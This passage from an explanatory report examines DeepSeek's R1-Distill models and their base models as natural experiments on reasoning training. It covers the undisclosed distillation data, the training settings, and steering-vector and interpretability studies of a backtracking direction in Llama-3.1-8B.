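# DeepSeek-R1 distilled models as natural experiments on reasoning training

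## The R1-Distill models and why researchers compare them with their base models

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers a question, it writes a long reasoning trace in which it tries approaches, checks results and sometimes switches to a different approach. Together with R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller models that write in the same way, called the R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made each of them by further training a public model, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 sample responses from the R1 project. In this report, "base model" means the model DeepSeek started from, and "pair" means a base model and the R1-Distill model trained from it.

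R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to good ones. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied RL to a model that had only learned to predict text. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout, but not the reasoning itself. During training, the responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. R1 itself then went through further rounds of RL and of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. DeepSeek used only SFT to train the R1-Distill models. They learned to imitate text that came mostly from larger models, which is what "distillation" means here.

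The table lists the six pairs and the share of problems each distilled model solved on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Guo and colleagues measured these shares. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a network.

| Distilled model | Base model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
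| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write a long trace first, scored 9.3% on the same test, so these scores were striking for small models. By May 2025, though, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, rated a newer 8B distilled model from DeepSeek level with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the runs behind the *First-step Evaluation Report*, the 32B model scored 5.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. Qwen3.5-4B, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 11.5% and also did better on the other three tests. The best current models are much further ahead, so there is little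 reason to pick an R1-Distill model today for its answers.

Researchers still study these models because the weights of both the distilled models and their base models are public. DeepSeek released the distilled weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone with the weights can record what happens inside the network as it generates text, change it, and watch the effect. R1 is also open, but it has 671 billion parameters, while the smallest distilled model runs on an ordinary graphics card. The two models in a pair also perform very differently. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested four of the pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Llama-3.1-8B solved 32% of the problems, and its distilled version solved 94%.

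### A comparison that no researcher designed

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. One of its examples is the minimum alcohol price that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Researchers compared alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the change, and compared the trend with England's, which had no such policy.

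For the R1-Distill models, the event is DeepSeek's single round of SFT, and researchers compare the same network before and after it. This comparison is cleaner in one respect than a natural experiment in public health. Researchers can't go back to the Scotland of 2017, and much besides the price of alcohol changed there in the following years. The base model is still available unchanged, so researchers can give both models the same problem or run both over an identical reasoning trace. Only DeepSeek's training changed the weights, so any difference between the models comes from that training. It is harder to tell which part of the training caused a difference, because the samples had a chat format and a conversational tone as well as long reasoning.

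The two networks also represent information in roughly the same way, because the distilled model began as an exact copy of its base. A pattern of activations that means something in one therefore has a fair chance of meaning something similar in the other, so it makes sense to find a pattern in the base and test it in the distilled model. Two networks trained from separate random starts don't have this correspondence.

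All of this depends on comparing each model with its true base, which not every study does. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five R1-Distill models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary ones, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty or backtracked (abandoned the current approach and tried another). But the study compared the 8B, 14B and 32B models with the Instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already gone through their makers' chat training and were not the versions DeepSeek started from. The figures are therefore good evidence of how reasoning models differ from chat models, but weaker evidence of what DeepSeek's training changed.

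Researchers can also compare results across pairs, because DeepSeek gave six different bases nearly the same training, with the same samples and only small differences in settings. If a finding holds in both a Llama pair and a Qwen pair, it is probably not a quirk of one company's earlier training. Comparisons across sizes are harder to interpret because the bases differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen bases had specialised in mathematics, unlike the two larger ones, and the 70B Llama had already learned to follow instructions. A difference between the 7B and 14B pairs could therefore come from size or from the 7B base's earlier mathematics training.

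It is also possible to hold the base fixed and vary the training, because three public reasoning models all descend from Qwen2.5-32B:

- R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-Distill-32B for short) got SFT alone.
- The model card of Qwen's *QwQ-32B* lists both SFT and RL.
- Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B got RL alone. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, ran it directly on the base, with a reward of 1 when the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

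With these three models, a researcher can check whether an internal change accompanies reasoning training in general or only imitation of a teacher. DeepSeek also trained this base with RL alone. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model, but DeepSeek's list of released weights does not include it, so outsiders work with Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu and colleagues published its weights, code and roughly 129,000 training problems. Comparisons among the three models still require care because different teams trained them on different problems and for different lengths of time, so they differ in much more than the use of imitation or reward.

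The word "experiment" applies only loosely here, because DeepSeek picked the base models instead of assigning them to treatments at random. Craig and colleagues prefer a broad definition of natural experiments, but they mention narrower ones that require "as-if randomised" assignment, and the R1-Distill models would not qualify under those. In their scheme, comparing a single distilled model with its base is a before-and-after study with no control group. A suitable control would be the same base after an equally long round of SFT on text without long reasoning, but DeepSeek released no such model.

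There is also only one training run per pair. If DeepSeek had shuffled the samples differently, the distilled model would have ended up with different weights, and nobody knows which of the internal changes would have appeared again. Using more test prompts would give a more precise measurement of the two networks, but it would not resolve this uncertainty.

### The basic tools

All these models are transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, 1,536 of them in the case of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

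$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) works on one token at a time. Layers add to the list without overwriting it, so what an early layer added can still be available to a late one. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. The list's values while the model runs are called activations.

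A list of 1,536 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that may represent a concept or influence a behaviour. Researchers need to test case by case whether a given behaviour has its own direction.

The simplest way to look for one is the difference of means. Collect activations from places where the model shows the behaviour, collect others for comparison, and subtract the averages:

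$$u = \text{mean}(D_+) - \text{mean}(D_-)$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. At two places where the model backtracks, the activations are (4, 3) and (6, 1), with an average of (5, 2). At two places where it doesn't, they are (1, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). The difference between the averages is u = (3, 1). If a new token has activation (2, 2), adding u moves it to (5, 3), closer to the backtracking examples, and subtracting u moves it to (−1, 1). A vector that researchers add in this way while the model generates text is called a steering vector. They usually multiply it by a strength first, and too high a strength turns the output into nonsense.

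Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used real reasoning traces to compute a vector for each behaviour. They had GPT-4o label the sentences of 500 traces by behaviour. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled stretches, including the token just before each stretch, where the model is about to switch, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. To choose a layer, they estimated how strongly the vector would change the next-token prediction at each one. They avoided the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect which word is present. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking.

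The concern about early layers applies to the whole method, because a difference of means captures everything that differs between the two collections. If backtracking sentences nearly always contain "wait", the vector may mostly represent that word rather than the change of plan. Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering.

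Ablation addresses that second gap. It means removing a feature, direction or component to see what depends on it. To ablate the direction u = (3, 1) from the activation (2, 2), work out how much of the activation lies along u and take that part away:

$$(2, 2) - \frac{2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1}{3^2 + 1^2}\,(3, 1) = (2, 2) - 0.8\,(3, 1) = (-0.4,\ 1.2)$$

What remains has no component along u. If the model then stops backtracking but otherwise writes as well as before, its backtracking probably depended on u. The quality of the rest of its writing matters because almost any damage to a network will stop it from doing something. A sensible check is to repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same length.

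Both methods require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and the f's give how strongly each is active. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation while keeping nearly all of the f's at zero. For example, suppose the dictionary holds three directions in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Training favours using the third alone because then fewer directions are active. A feature is one of these directions together with the inputs on which it is active. A person or another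 language model names the feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most and guessing what they have in common.

Those guesses can be wrong, and the dictionary itself depends partly on chance. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of the features in large sparse autoencoders matched when training started from a different random seed. Venhoff and colleagues' own dictionary had just 15 features for whole sentences, and about 93% of them matched across five runs. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder finds directions that account for variation in the activations, and these may not cause anything. Researchers therefore have to test a feature that looks like "backtracking" with steering or ablation before they can say it has a causal effect.

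### New machinery, or old machinery in a new use?

When a distilled model backtracks and its base model hardly does, researchers who study these pairs want to know whether the training created new mechanisms or put mechanisms already in the base model to a new use.

Researchers can use these tools to partly test whether the base model already had the mechanisms behind the distilled model's reasoning. If it did, they should be able to find the relevant direction in the base model, and perhaps produce the behaviour by steering the base model along it. The results so far do not fully agree. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the distilled model but not when added to the base model. They conclude that the training repurposed an existing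 representation. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation installs new ones.

The two papers share authors and both cover the 8B Llama pair, so a difference in models can't fully explain their disagreement. Some of it may be about what "machinery" means. If a direction already exists in the base model but later layers react to it only after distillation, both papers' descriptions fit the same network.

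## What DeepSeek disclosed about the distillation, and what it withheld

Both papers attribute the differences they found to DeepSeek's training, so it matters what that training contained. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gave rounded sample counts and a short account of how DeepSeek had made the samples. Nature then published a revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. The Nature paper's supplement and the January 2026 version of the original paper both give exact sample counts and the training settings for all six distilled models. DeepSeek has not released the samples themselves, apart from a few examples.

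### Which model wrote the reasoning samples

R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the text-prediction model on which DeepSeek had first tried RL. DeepSeek turned it into R1 in four steps, and made the data for the small models along the way:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand long reasoning traces, so that RL would have a stable and readable starting point.
2. It ran RL on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping the trace in one language.
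3. It had the resulting model write about 600,000 reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds. Then it went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the whole set.
4. It ran RL again on all kinds of prompts, with extra rewards for being helpful and harmless. The result was R1.

DeepSeek trained the six distilled models on the 800,000 samples from step 3. It found that adding RL improved them a good deal further, but it released only the versions trained with SFT alone.

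The finished R1 wrote none of the reasoning samples, because they were part of its own training data. DeepSeek's shorter descriptions obscure this. Its model card for *DeepSeek-R1* describes the samples as "generated by DeepSeek-R1", and the Nature supplement has nearly the same phrase. But the supplement refers readers to its data section for details, and there DeepSeek attributes the samples to the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from the first round of RL. The first version of the paper gives the same account, so the detailed description is the one to trust.

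This probably makes little difference for problem-solving. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek reports results for each stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It calls the three intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and judging by the order of the steps, Dev2 must have written the samples. Dev2 solved 30.4% of the hard problems, compared with 34.4% for the finished R1 and 17.1% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone.

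The last round of RL matters more for other behaviour. DeepSeek reports that safety training made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, where it scored 63.7% and could have scored over 70% without that training. The distilled models can't have learned those refusals from the reasoning samples, although they may have learned other refusals from the remaining 200,000 samples. "Distilled from R1" is therefore imprecise, because the small models were trained on the same examples as R1, but from different starting weights and without the final round of RL.

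People also shaped how the teacher wrote. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and DeepSeek wanted traces that users would find more natural. For step 1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using those examples as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that began by working out what the problem meant and included reflection and verification. It said the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

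DeepSeek's editing for tone complicates the use of hesitation words, such as "wait" or "hmm", which researchers often count as signs of backtracking or checking. "Wait" was nearly absent from R1-Zero's responses early in training and became frequent after about 8,000 steps of RL with no human examples, so the annotators did not invent these words. But the distilled models learned them from a teacher whose first training examples had been edited for tone, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of the habit comes from the edit.

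### What the 800,000 samples contain

The counts and average lengths below are DeepSeek's. The shares follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
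| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 100% |

General samples are more than a fifth of the set but only about 6% of its text. If every token counted equally in training, mathematics and code made up over nine tenths of what the models learned from. The four other domains add up to 627,000 samples, more than the 600,000 that DeepSeek gives for reasoning, probably because DeepSeek described some software engineering, such as program repair and web development, as non-reasoning data, while the table seems to count it as code.

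DeepSeek made the reasoning samples by rejection sampling, drawing several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. Where it could, it checked correctness with fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with a reference. For some other problems, it gave the question, the reference answer and the response to DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, and asked it to judge the response. In the one judging prompt that DeepSeek published, V3 must write an analysis before choosing between "correct" and "incorrect".

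A rule that compares only final answers will pass a trace that makes a mistake halfway through and then corrects it, but will usually reject one that leaves the same mistake uncorrected. The distilled models could therefore learn from mistakes that the teacher corrected, but rarely from those it didn't.

DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because the teacher's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. It gave no thresholds for these filters. The code example it printed has several lines of Python in the trace but no formatted code block, so the filter apparently detected code formatting rather than code itself.

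The mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023. To keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words (a 10-gram) with an evaluation question or its solution. It concedes that this can't catch paraphrases, and that benchmarks released before 2024 may have leaked into the data. AIME 2024 is less likely to have leaked than MATH500, whose problems are older. DeepSeek's filter also couldn't remove any test questions from the data Alibaba and Meta had already used to train the base models.

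It is unclear how many different problems the samples cover. The RL data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics prompts, while the SFT set has 395,285 mathematics samples. The additional samples could be many new problems or many solutions to each old one. Science had 22,000 RL prompts but only 10,124 SFT samples. DeepSeek says that it added new prompts at this stage, but not how many.

#### The general samples

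The general samples cover writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, but it left this out for simple messages such as "hello".

DeepSeek asked for these traces to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting. Each trace was supposed to begin with who the user was and what they needed, including needs they had not stated. Human annotators then checked the outputs. The small models therefore had two teachers, one that RL had trained to solve problems and one that followed instructions about how thinking should look.

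DeepSeek printed three full examples, in which hesitation words play different roles. The first is a competition problem about the minimum of a sum of square roots. Its trace starts from a geometric picture, gets stuck, and switches to calculus with the word "Alternatively". "Wait" appears four times, once before a check that finds nothing wrong, and never before a change of method. In the second, a small programming exercise, "wait" appears three times and the code doesn't change. The third is a poem about tentacles, and its trace contains a plan for the theme and rhyme scheme, one "hmm" and no "wait". Counting "wait" as backtracking would misclassify the first two examples. DeepSeek chose all three, so they don't show how common these patterns are in the full set.

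#### A bundle of changes

DeepSeek used all this in a single round of SFT. Nearly all the samples have one question and one response, mostly in Chinese or English. Five of the six base models had not gone through chat training, so in the same run they learned to reason at length, answer as an assistant, separate the trace from the final answer, and describe themselves as DeepSeek's product. When one user asked the 7B Qwen model to introduce itself, it replied that it was DeepSeek-R1, an assistant made by DeepSeek.

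Mathematics and code account for the most tokens, so they are the first place to look for the source of a new feature. Rare material can also be the source, since a model may need only a few hundred examples to learn, for instance, a new name for itself.

### How the six training runs differed

DeepSeek used the same basic recipe for all six models. It trained each one for two to three epochs (passes over the data), with 64 samples per training step and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. If each sample took one place in a batch, each run took between 25,000 and 38,000 steps. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of epochs for each model, so one may have been trained for three epochs and another for two.

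The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, differed between models. In every run it fell gradually to a tenth of its starting value.

| Distilled model | Base model | Earlier training of the base | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Specialised in mathematics | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialised in mathematics | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
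| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General text | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General text | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General text | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The learning rate for the smallest model was five times the rate for the largest. Developers commonly use lower rates for larger models, but size doesn't explain all the differences here, since the 8B Llama got a lower rate than the 32B Qwen. This matters most for comparing the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama pairs, which look like a natural match because they are close in size. Their bases differ, and the Qwen model also trained at 1.6 times the Llama's rate. The 70B model had the lowest rate and a base that already followed instructions, so either could explain a smaller internal change in that model.

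The networks themselves also changed a little. On its model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek mentions that it slightly changed the configurations and tokenizers of the base models, and asks users to run the distilled models with its own settings. (A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens.) It does not list the changes there, but anyone can compare the published configuration files. For the 1.5B pair, two differences stand out:

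- The base has a maximum text length of 4,096 tokens, and the distilled model has one of 131,072.
- The base uses a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the possible next tokens. The distilled model has a separate matrix for each job, so training could change how it chooses a word without changing how it reads one.

The length limit is a problem for researchers who run both models on the same trace. The average mathematics sample has 6,094 tokens, so a typical trace would far exceed the length the 1.5B base was configured for. Odd activations late in the trace might then come from its length rather than from the base's lack of reasoning training. Featherless' *Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B RoPE 300k* describes an attempted fix, a copy of this base with the same weights but a limit of 32,768 tokens. The copy also changes the number that governs how the model encodes positions from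 10,000 to 300,000. The distilled 1.5B model kept 10,000, so the modified copy can take longer texts but no longer matches the distilled model in this setting.

Researchers also need to account for changes to the tokenizers. If they run the same text through each model's own tokenizer and chat template, the tokens may differ, so the activations won't line up position by position. Giving both models the same list of token IDs avoids this, as long as each ID stands for the same text in both.

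DeepSeek and NVIDIA name different base models for the distilled 8B Llama model. NVIDIA, which hosts it, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek, which trained it, lists Llama-3.1-8B on its model card and in its table of training settings.

DeepSeek's account leaves unclear whether the released R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on the few thousand edited traces from step 1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek describes an RL experiment on the 7B model and says it "uses the same cold start data as DeepSeek-R1", meaning those traces, but doesn't mention them anywhere else as training data for the small models. The experiment may have used a special version of the 7B model, or the released model may have been trained on some extra data.

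### What is still not public

DeepSeek has released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models, along with code for running them. In the Nature supplement, it also points readers to a "data sample" on GitHub, which is far from the full set. The Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, lists the post-training data for *DeepSeek-R1* as "not specified or documented" and notes that the repository has no training code. That verdict is a bit harsh now that DeepSeek has published counts, filters and settings, but it is fair about the data itself. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing which public datasets it uses, though that score covers DeepSeek's models in general rather than these 800,000 samples in particular.

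The following would help most in comparing the pairs, and DeepSeek has not published it:

- the full set of prompts and the number of distinct problems among them
- the traces and answers that it kept
- the responses that it rejected, the number of attempts per prompt, and the share that failed
- the exact filter rules, such as how long a paragraph had to be to count as long
- a breakdown of the general samples, including how many concern the model's identity
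- the Dev2 checkpoint that wrote the reasoning samples
- snapshots of the distilled models during training, which would show when a feature or behaviour first appeared
- the order of the samples and the number of epochs for each model

The Dev2 checkpoint may be the most useful item on the list after the samples themselves. DeepSeek estimates that making the SFT data took about 5,000 H800 GPU hours, worth roughly $10,000. With the checkpoint and the prompts, another laboratory could produce a similar set at modest cost, including the wrong answers that DeepSeek threw away. Because DeepSeek released neither, the makers of open substitutes have had to sample the finished R1 on problems they chose themselves.

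## A backtracking direction found in both Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version

Researchers outside DeepSeek cannot trace a distilled model's habits to the training samples that produced them, but they can compare its behaviour with the base model's and look inside both networks for the cause of any difference. Many started with backtracking because it is easy to notice in the distilled models and rare in their base models.

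### How the behaviour changed

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared five distilled models with five ordinary ones and had GPT-4o sort the models' sentences into six kinds: restating the problem, deducing, recalling facts, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. They gave GPT-4o a one-line definition of each kind, with backtracking defined as the model deciding to change its approach. In one example, R1 is working on a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. It considers a city without residential buildings, then writes "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", which GPT-4o marks as backtracking.

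The distilled and comparison models spent similar shares of their answers restating the problem and deducing. The distilled models spent more on expressing uncertainty and backtracking, and somewhat more on testing examples, while the comparison models spent more on recalling facts. The distilled models' answers were almost twice as long. The real difference is probably larger, because the study cut off every response at 1,000 tokens and DeepSeek's training samples averaged more than five times that length.

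Three of the comparison models were Instruct versions instead of true bases. For the 1.5B model, the paper's text names the true base, but the figure names an Instruct model. Instruct models have learned to give tidy explanations, which could account for their larger share of recalled facts. We also can't tell from the figures how often the true 8B, 14B or 32B base models backtrack.

GPT-4o's labels are another possible source of error, and Venhoff and colleagues mention both false positives and false negatives. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that such errors can reverse a trend. They had a panel of experts label 60 sentences that the open model OLMo-3 wrote before and after RL. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, mainly because the model labeled sentences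 in the base model's text as revisions when the experts did not. A second judge's labels also showed a rise. If GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in the 2025 comparison, its labels would have understated the difference between the two groups, so the basic finding probably holds.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, compared the structure of whole traces. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each trace into a tree of partial solutions and the path the model took through the tree. Each move on the path is a calculation, a return to check something, or a return to try another route, so the method distinguishes self-verification from backtracking. The researchers checked the results for R1's traces on MATH500 by hand and found 81% of them correct.

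They then measured how similar a 14B Qwen model was to R1 before and after distillation, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They treated R1 as the teacher, although an earlier checkpoint generated the samples. In their other test, the Game of 24, the task is to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24.

| Test | What they compared with R1 | Base model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
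| MATH500 | Shape of the tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH500 | Pattern of moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24 | Shape of the tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24 | Pattern of moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

On MATH500, distillation hardly changed how the model divided up a problem, but it brought the mix of calculating, checking and backtracking much closer to R1's. The distilled models also explored and verified more than their base models. The share of their attempts that reached a correct answer often fell, but in the Game of 24 they did better overall because they made more attempts and varied them more.

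Zeng and colleagues say that a distilled model may score below its base on MATH500, but on the same problems Kou and colleagues measured 35.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and 89.5% for its distilled version. These results are hard to reconcile unless the models that Zeng and colleagues call Qwen2.5 were the chat versions, or a length limit cut off many of the distilled models' traces. If the models were chat versions, this comparison has the same weakness as the sentence counts.

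### Steering vectors from the distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) then looked for directions behind these behaviours in the 1.5B, 8B and 14B distilled models, using 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They computed a difference of means for each behaviour at every layer, using up to ten tokens from each stretch of text that GPT-4o had labelled. Finally, they rescaled each vector to the average length of the activations at its layer, so that the vectors would have equal strength when applied.

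That left them with one candidate vector per layer, and they needed to know at which layer the vector mattered most. The direct method is activation patching: change the activation at one layer, run the rest of the network again, and see how much the output changes. Testing every layer and every position this way takes a great many runs. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

$$\Delta L \approx u_\ell^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}$$

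Here $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $u_\ell$ is the candidate vector, and $L$ is some measure of the model's next-token prediction. The derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes with each entry of the activation, and one forward and one backward pass compute it for all layers. If the derivative is (0.2, −0.1), the estimated effect of adding the vector u = (3, 1) from the earlier example is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The estimate is a quick way to choose a layer, but it measures the effect poorly because it assumes the derivative stays constant as the vector is added. That is reasonable for a small change, but adding a whole steering vector may be a large one.

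Venhoff and colleagues also don't specify the comparison distribution in their published formula. Their $L$ is KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They can't be comparing with the model's own unchanged prediction, because the divergence from that is zero, its minimum. The derivative would then also be zero, and every layer would score zero.

The estimates peaked in the middle layers, though the exact measure is unclear. For backtracking, the team chose layer 12 in the 8B Llama model, layer 17 in the 1.5B Qwen model and layer 29 in the 14B one. The Llama model's first layers also scored high, but the team avoided these early layers, which are tied to specific words.

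Like the backtracking vector, the vectors for the other behaviours worked both when added and when subtracted. The paper's one full example uses the vector for recalling facts. The task was to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the vector added, the 14B model explained the deck and the formula at length, and correctly counted 39 cards that aren't hearts. With the vector subtracted, it went straight to the calculation and used 27 instead of 39. One example proves little, but it suggests that subtracting the vector can make a model get facts wrong as well as state fewer of them.

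Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions. The exceptions were the backtracking and uncertainty vectors, which overlapped moderately. This makes sense if a model tends to express doubt before it backtracks.

### A vector from the base model

None of this tells us where the backtracking direction came from, because all of the vectors came from distilled models. Ward and colleagues looked for the direction in the base model too. Their experiment had four steps:

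1. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran these same traces through both Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B and recorded the residual stream at layer 10.
3. In each model, they averaged the activations at positions shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
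4. They added each of the two vectors to each of the two models while it was generating text.

The positions in step 3 are the main change from the earlier method. Ward and colleagues tried several distances and got the strongest effect with activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. These vectors worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself. The model has not yet written its next "wait" at that point, so the vector is less likely to represent only that word and may capture whatever leads up to the change of plan.

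Ward and colleagues measured the share of words in the steered text that were "wait" or "hmm". The results for the four combinations were as follows:

| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Many more hesitation words | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | Many more hesitation words | No backtracking |

In the distilled model, the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Ward, Lin and colleagues called this combination of results "weird" in a short summary on the forum LessWrong.

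The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, but that is a weak baseline here. The distilled model started as a copy of the base, and both were given identical text, so almost any vector computed this way might be similar in both. Comparing 0.74 with the similarity for another vector, such as the deduction vector, would show whether it is high for this pair of models. The steering results are better evidence that the two vectors share the component that causes backtracking.

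#### Random noise and other baselines

To test whether any large change to the activations could increase the use of "wait", Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions on the distilled model: adding the average activation, adding random noise, increasing each activation's magnitude without changing its direction, adding the vector for deduction, and adding the vector for restating the problem. None of these raised the use of "wait" as much as the backtracking vector did.

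Random noise did make "wait" a little more frequent, and the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the distilled model has learned to backtrack when its activations are abnormal for any reason, whether noise or a mistake in the reasoning. This is a guess, and Ward and colleagues left the question for later work. If it is right, a small part of the backtracking vector's effect may also come from disturbing the activations rather than from the vector's specific direction.

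#### Whether the vector simply raises the word "wait"

A less interesting explanation would be that the vector directly raises the probability of words like "wait". The logit lens can test this. At the end of the network, the model scores each possible next token $t$ by multiplying the residual stream with that token's own vector $w_t$. Researchers can apply the same multiplication to a steering vector and skip all the layers in between:

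$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} w_t \cdot v$$

$B$ is the set of tokens that contain "wait" or "but", and $s(v)$ is the average amount by which the vector $v$ would raise their scores. The value of $s(v)$ was not clearly positive for the base model's vector from layer 10. It was high for vectors from later layers, but those vectors were worse at producing backtracking.

This rules out only the direct path from the vector to the word. The model still outputs "wait", so the roughly twenty layers after layer 10 must turn the direction into that word. Later studies examine this part of the path, looking at the crosscoder features that promote or suppress "wait" and at the circuit behind the word in the 7B Qwen model.

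#### A poor predictor of backtracking

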